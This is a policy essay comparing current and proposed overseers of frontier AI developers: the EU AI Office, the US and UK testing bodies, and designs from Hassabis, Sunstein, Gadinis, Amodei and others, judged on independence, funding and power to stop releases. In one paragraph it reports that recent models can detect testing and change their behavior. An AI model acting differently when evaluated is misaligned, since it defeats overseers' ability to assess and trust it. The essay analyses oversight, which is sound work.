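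The EU AI Office is most exposed to political pressure through the European Commission, which both supervises American developers and negotiates trade with the American government. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. A commissioner might decide that a fine on a leading developer wasn't worth a trade dispute, and the office could not overrule that decision. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can formally warn the office about a dangerous model, which is a partial check. But the Commission selects the panel's members, and a warning does not oblige it to punish anyone.

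The office's mandate has grown since 2025, unlike those of the other two bodies. It now includes enforcement powers, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed letting the office supervise many products that developers build on their own models. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them against a developer that resists.

| | US center (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
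|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive direction | Government decision | Commission decision, with powers in the AI Act |
| Who chooses the head | Commerce Department, subject to the White House | Science department | European Commission |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes, since August 2026 |
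| Main changes since 2025 | Two new names, no public reports, staff reporting to the White House | New name and a narrower focus on security | Enforcement powers |

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that real accountability requires an overseer that can see what an organization does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong because it can do all three. By the same test, the American and British testers can see what developers choose to show them, but they cannot demand justification or impose consequences. The EU's AI Office can do all three in law, if the Commission lets it. These comparisons leave out whether the overseer can understand what it sees. Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behavior, so even full access may not be enough.

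### Losing independence and never having it

The FTC lost its legal independence in 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down its commissioners' protection from dismissal, but it kept its powers over companies.

The testing center never had legal protection for its independence. The Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its head had no fixed term, no statute set out its responsibilities, and it had no legal right to publish. Its independence rested on the habit of letting experts test models and publish what they found. It would have scored close to zero on a legal index like Gilardi's both before and after 2026, so the index would not have shown any of the change.

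It is hard to know how much independence that habit showed. The reports that Budd praised exposed security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and compared Chinese models with American ones. These findings suited an administration that wanted to beat China. A report that embarrassed the White House or a favored American developer would be a better test, but no such report is well known. The center may have been free to publish mainly because it had not yet published anything unwelcome.

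Officials can more easily challenge a loss of independence in court if a statute protected it. Lisa Cook and the employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could sue because they had statutes to rely on. Burns had no term to defend, and no statute requires the center's staff to publish. Congress has been considering the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center's current work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would not give the center power over developers, but it would make the center harder to abolish, and it might create a duty that the staff or an outside group could enforce in court.

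## How well would the proposed AI regulators hold on to their authority?

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, and the Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements. In late September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This reliance on voluntary agreements could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Their leaders have joined calls for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.

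Five designs for a stronger overseer are in circulation. Their backers disagree mostly about whether the overseer should be public or private.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Industry would provide most of the money, because testing requires expensive computing and staff. If the danger grew, the body could also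 coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The administration circulated a draft executive order, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

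The model for these plans is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes rules for US brokerage firms, examines them and punishes violations. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it. Members fund it through fees, and it keeps the fines it collects. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board. The SEC approves its rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties.

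FINRA also enforces nearly a century of federal securities law, not just standards that the industry wrote (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). An AI body would have no comparable law to enforce unless Congress passed one. Courts also limit what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision.

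FINRA's record is mixed. Its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, though the SEC missed it too. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before it collapsed. The staff had not followed up properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates of deposit he sold fell within their authority. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely to commit misconduct as the average adviser.

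Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC backing it. That judgment is plausible, but it doesn't show that the SEC would do better alone. A fairer conclusion is that FINRA can discipline individual brokers but has done worse with large frauds at the edge of its authority.

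### A federal commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a more conventional government regulator, with five members and a chair. It could investigate developers, demand regular reports, write binding rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its rules and fines, and probably its emergency orders. Sunstein is undecided on whether the commission should license AI companies and whether the law should require them to fund it.

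Sunstein would prefer an independent commission but doubts that Congress can still create one after the Supreme Court's June ruling on removal protection. As a substitute, the president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Sunstein concedes that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still matter. The proposal, published in September, is a set of 16 short notes that Sunstein calls preliminary and tentative. Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency exists.

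### Licensed private verifiers

Independent verification organizations have advanced furthest in law, mostly in the states. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, survey the legislation:

- California passed a law in September that lets the state designate verifiers, but no developer has to use one.
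- Connecticut created a pilot program with up to five verifiers.
- Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028.
- In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department.

A separate federal draft, released in June, would give most of the licensing to the Commerce Department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

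Kalkar and colleagues support verifiers but warn that "momentum is outpacing design" and that poor design leaves room for capture. They want each finding to apply only to one version of a system in one use, because a later update or a new setting can change the risk. This limit is sensible, but it makes the timing of assessments important. If assessments took place every six months, a developer that released a new version every two months would release two out of three between assessments.

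### A standards board on the accounting model

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, rejects all the federal options in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, arguing that each one ends with an official whom the president can fire. Gadinis's alternative is a private board that writes a standard for AI developers, plus auditors who check whether developers follow it.

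The precedent for the proposed AI regulators is international accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write standards, and the profession ran it for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began to be paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

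Gadinis thinks developers already have most of what the board would need, including published safety policies, test reports and internal reviews. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. They lack somebody independent to check that the company followed its own process. So far the board is only a proposal in one professor's essay.

### Amodei's legislation

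On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an early outline of a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the developers, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace progress at the frontier. The government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (*AI*, 2026).

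Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published in June, would require developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them would prevent developers from picking the most lenient one.

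According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's latest proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. They would need Republican support to become law before the new Congress arrives, and that support looks unlikely.

### Six questions for each proposal

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest testing a supervisor's independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension." The table adds four more questions. Hassabis and Gadinis leave many details open, so their columns fill these gaps by assuming that the AI body would copy FINRA or the accounting board.

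| | FINRA-style body | Sunstein's commission | Licensed verifiers | Gadinis's board and auditors | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove its members? | Its own board, but the president can fire the SEC commissioners above it | The president, at will | A licensing agency can revoke a license, and a client can hire someone else | A foundation, while regulators can veto new appointments | Unsettled for evaluators |
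| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Perhaps industry, by law | Usually the developer | A foundation for the board, probably the developer for its auditor | Unsettled, though the June framework bars financial ties |
| Can a developer leave or choose another? | Yes at first; later only by giving up the US market | No | It can usually choose its verifier, and in California it can go without | It can probably choose its auditor, and it can leave unless a law requires audits | No, if evaluators are assigned |
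| What can it see? | Models up to 30 days before release | Whatever it can legally compel | Whatever the law or contract allows | Records of whether the developer met the standard | Roughly what an employee sees |
| What can it stop? | Nothing at first; later a US release | Violations of its rules, and imminent threats | Nothing, but it can refuse to certify | Nothing, but an auditor can refuse to approve | Evaluators nothing; the government risky training |
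| Would outsiders notice if it stopped using its power? | Only if it published its results | Partly, from its rules and court cases | Rarely | Yes for a weaker standard, less so for a lenient audit | Only if evaluators could publish freely |

The commission would be the most powerful of the five and the easiest for a president to control. The standards board would be much harder to control but could not stop anything. Several of the other answers are closer than they appear in the table.

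### Can a private body stay out of the White House's reach?

Gadinis has a point about federal agencies. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump could dismiss almost anyone Congress put in charge of AI, and in September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He could not dismiss the members of a private board.

But the 2024 ruling on FINRA suggests that a private body that can block a product probably needs a government agency to review its decisions. The president controls that agency, so a FINRA-style body would become exposed to White House influence once it gained real power over releases.

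How exposed a regulator is to presidential influence depends on who appoints its members. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise auditors, after the auditor Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts. The board is a private nonprofit funded by a levy, but the SEC appoints its members. The SEC removed the board's chairman in June 2021, five months after a change of president, and the next chair left in July 2025, six months after another change. The SEC does not choose FINRA's governors, so a president who wanted to influence it would have to work through FINRA's rules and appeals, which is slower and easier to see.

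An AI body should copy FINRA on this point. Its hold on its authority also depends on who in the government supervises it. Claims Journal reported that the SEC would do so under the administration's plan, while Gadinis describes a version in which a Treasury official would. A commission that votes on rules in public, such as the SEC, leaves more evidence of interference than a single official does.

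This history also weakens Gadinis's case. Accounting has private standards, but Congress decided that the auditors who apply them needed a public supervisor. That supervisor's leadership now tends to change with the president. A similar system for AI would probably need a public supervisor too, since a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

Standard-setters have also given way under pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the chairman of the US accounting standards board to loosen the rules that made banks write down troubled assets to market prices. They threatened to change the rules themselves if the board didn't. Three weeks later, the board voted to loosen them. Its members kept their jobs and its funding was secure, but Congress could take away its authority over the subject.

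An AI standards board would be in a weaker position than that, because no law would require anyone to follow its standard. State law could give the board some authority without a federal agency, since Illinois will soon require audits and those audits need a standard. Congress could remove that authority by overriding the Illinois law. Anthropic's June framework proposes that Congress do this only if it creates a federal system at least as strict.

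Sunstein's presidential promise protects less than any of these arrangements. A president who breaks it faces only political consequences, and it doesn't bind the next president. Even legal duties have offered weak protection when courts could not fully enforce them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Still, the promise is easy to ask for, and a refusal would give senators useful information before they voted on the commission.

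### Would industry control an industry-funded body from the start?

Hassabis runs one of the companies that the Standards Body would test, industry would provide most of its funding, and developers would help design the first tests. An advocate of strict regulation could reasonably argue that this design builds in regulatory capture.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the proposed regulator to credit rating agencies, whose dependence on the companies they rated damaged public trust in 2008. It also reports concern about "composition drift," in which public members of a board gradually acquire conflicts of interest. On a board with 11 public members and 10 from industry, industry members who vote together need only one public member's vote for a majority. That vote might come from someone who expects to work for a developer later. Banning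 such jobs for a few years after board service would therefore protect the board's independence more than a slightly larger public majority would.

The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that paying regulators from a pool is better than having the companies they oversee pay them directly. The protection depends on how the pool is funded. Suppose five developers fund a regulator's $200 million budget and the largest pays 40%. If membership is voluntary, that developer can cut the budget by $80 million by leaving. A compulsory fee removes that threat, though developers could still bargain over its terms, as drug companies do with the FDA.

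The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a further separation, in which money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model and the industry would pay for shared testing equipment. This seems like the right division, because a developer gains more from influencing the definition of "safe" than from influencing the equipment. Someone would still have to find the outside money, which would be a small item in a government budget or a foundation's portfolio and vulnerable to cuts.

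Stigler's theory that an industry wants regulation to keep newcomers out applies only partly here. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups, and would put open-source representatives on the board. But a small developer whose first model reached the frontier would face the same review as Google with far less money and staff. The review could also be harder on openly released models, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

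Support from the largest companies doesn't prove that a regulator would be weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for regulation have led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. But Anthropic's June framework would assign evaluators to the company and let the government block its models, which a company seeking a friendly regulator would be unlikely to request. A better test of capture is whether companies keep supporting those provisions when a real bill contains them.

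### When does voluntary become compulsory?

Under Hassabis's plan, review would become compulsory once the tests proved "effective and robust," but the plan doesn't specify who would decide that. Developers would have a reason to keep finding faults in the tests. A statute could avoid this by making review compulsory on a set date, such as 18 months after the body opens, unless Congress votes to delay it.

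Oversight that starts out voluntary can work. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members and expelled those that failed, long before the government took over the job. But the clearing house opened in 1853, 60 years before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, and AI developers are asking for rules because they expect AI to gain dangerous abilities within a few years.

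Few developers could afford to leave the US market to avoid compulsory review, but foreign developers with little business there have less to lose. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* expresses doubt that China would heed an American body. Compulsory review could keep a Chinese company from selling its models in the United States, but it could not stop Americans from downloading models the company had released openly.

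### Seeing a danger and being able to stop it

Giving outside reviewers a model thirty days before release may be too late and leave them too little time. In the Hugging Face case, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. If the company's own staff needed about two months, outsiders with a month and a finished model could easily miss something similar. A regulator whose authority covers releases may also hesitate to act on warnings about internal use, as FINRA's experience with Stanford suggests.

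Evaluators inside the company would see much more, and Amodei's outline is the best of the five for detecting problems. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervisors, unlike Anthropic's evaluators, are not paid by the bank they oversee, have a known series of steps from a question to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would let a supervisor halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

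They also admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most," because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions like these, so they have some stake in the idea. Amodei's outline avoids this weakness by giving the government the power to block training, but that again leaves the decision subject to the White House. Amodei's November outline should explicitly give evaluators the right to tell Congress or the public if they report a danger and officials do nothing.

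Licensed verifiers' only power over a developer is to refuse certification. That power would matter if a developer needed a certificate to sell its model, or if insurers and large customers insisted on one. Neither is true in California, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to ask for an assessment.

### Could the overseer have too much power?

Opponents of new regulators worry about the opposite failure, in which a protected overseer blocks useful products and nobody can correct it. Regulators do have an incentive to be too cautious. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a 60-day delay would remove that risk but cost the public $500 million in lost benefits. The delay would prevent an expected loss of only $200 million, but an official who would be blamed for an accident and not for the delay might order it anyway.

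Sunstein's commission would generally have to weigh costs and benefits when it writes rules, and courts could review its actions. Both safeguards are reasonable. Emergency stops should also expire after a short time unless someone else extends them, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. A cost-benefit rule would force the regulator to state the probability it assumes in this example, but in AI that probability would still be a guess, and estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance were 10%, the delay would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion and be well worth it.

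Anthropic and OpenAI called the government's interventions in June excessive, according to Claims Journal. Those interventions came from officials who answer directly to the president, so independence is not the main source of overreach so far. An independent commission with published rules might have been more restrained. But the administration lifted its restrictions within weeks, and an independent commission that had made the same mistake might have defended it for longer.

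### Would anyone notice?

An overseer can stop using its power without any change to its membership, budget or legal mandate. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Everybody could see that collapse, but an AI overseer's inaction might stay hidden for years.

FINRA is better on openness than its critics allow. It publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which let Egan and his colleagues count the repeat offenders. An AI standards body that published every test result, even after a delay for security reasons, would let researchers make similar counts. The administration, by contrast, has not let the public read its testing framework, though it discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release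 AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

Gadinis's board would do best here because it would have to publish any change to its standard. When the US accounting board loosened its rules in 2009, outsiders noticed at once. The publicity let people argue about the change and judge the board afterward, though it did not prevent the change.

Outsiders would also need to know when an overseer chose not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have it record those choices and have somebody review them. They would also require a way of stopping developers that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation. A record of zero stops could mean that developers were careful or that the overseer was timid. A drill in which the overseer orders a developer to halt a training run for an hour would at least show whether the order reaches the right people and whether they obey. It wouldn't show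 whether the overseer would give the same order when a stop would cost the developer billions of dollars.
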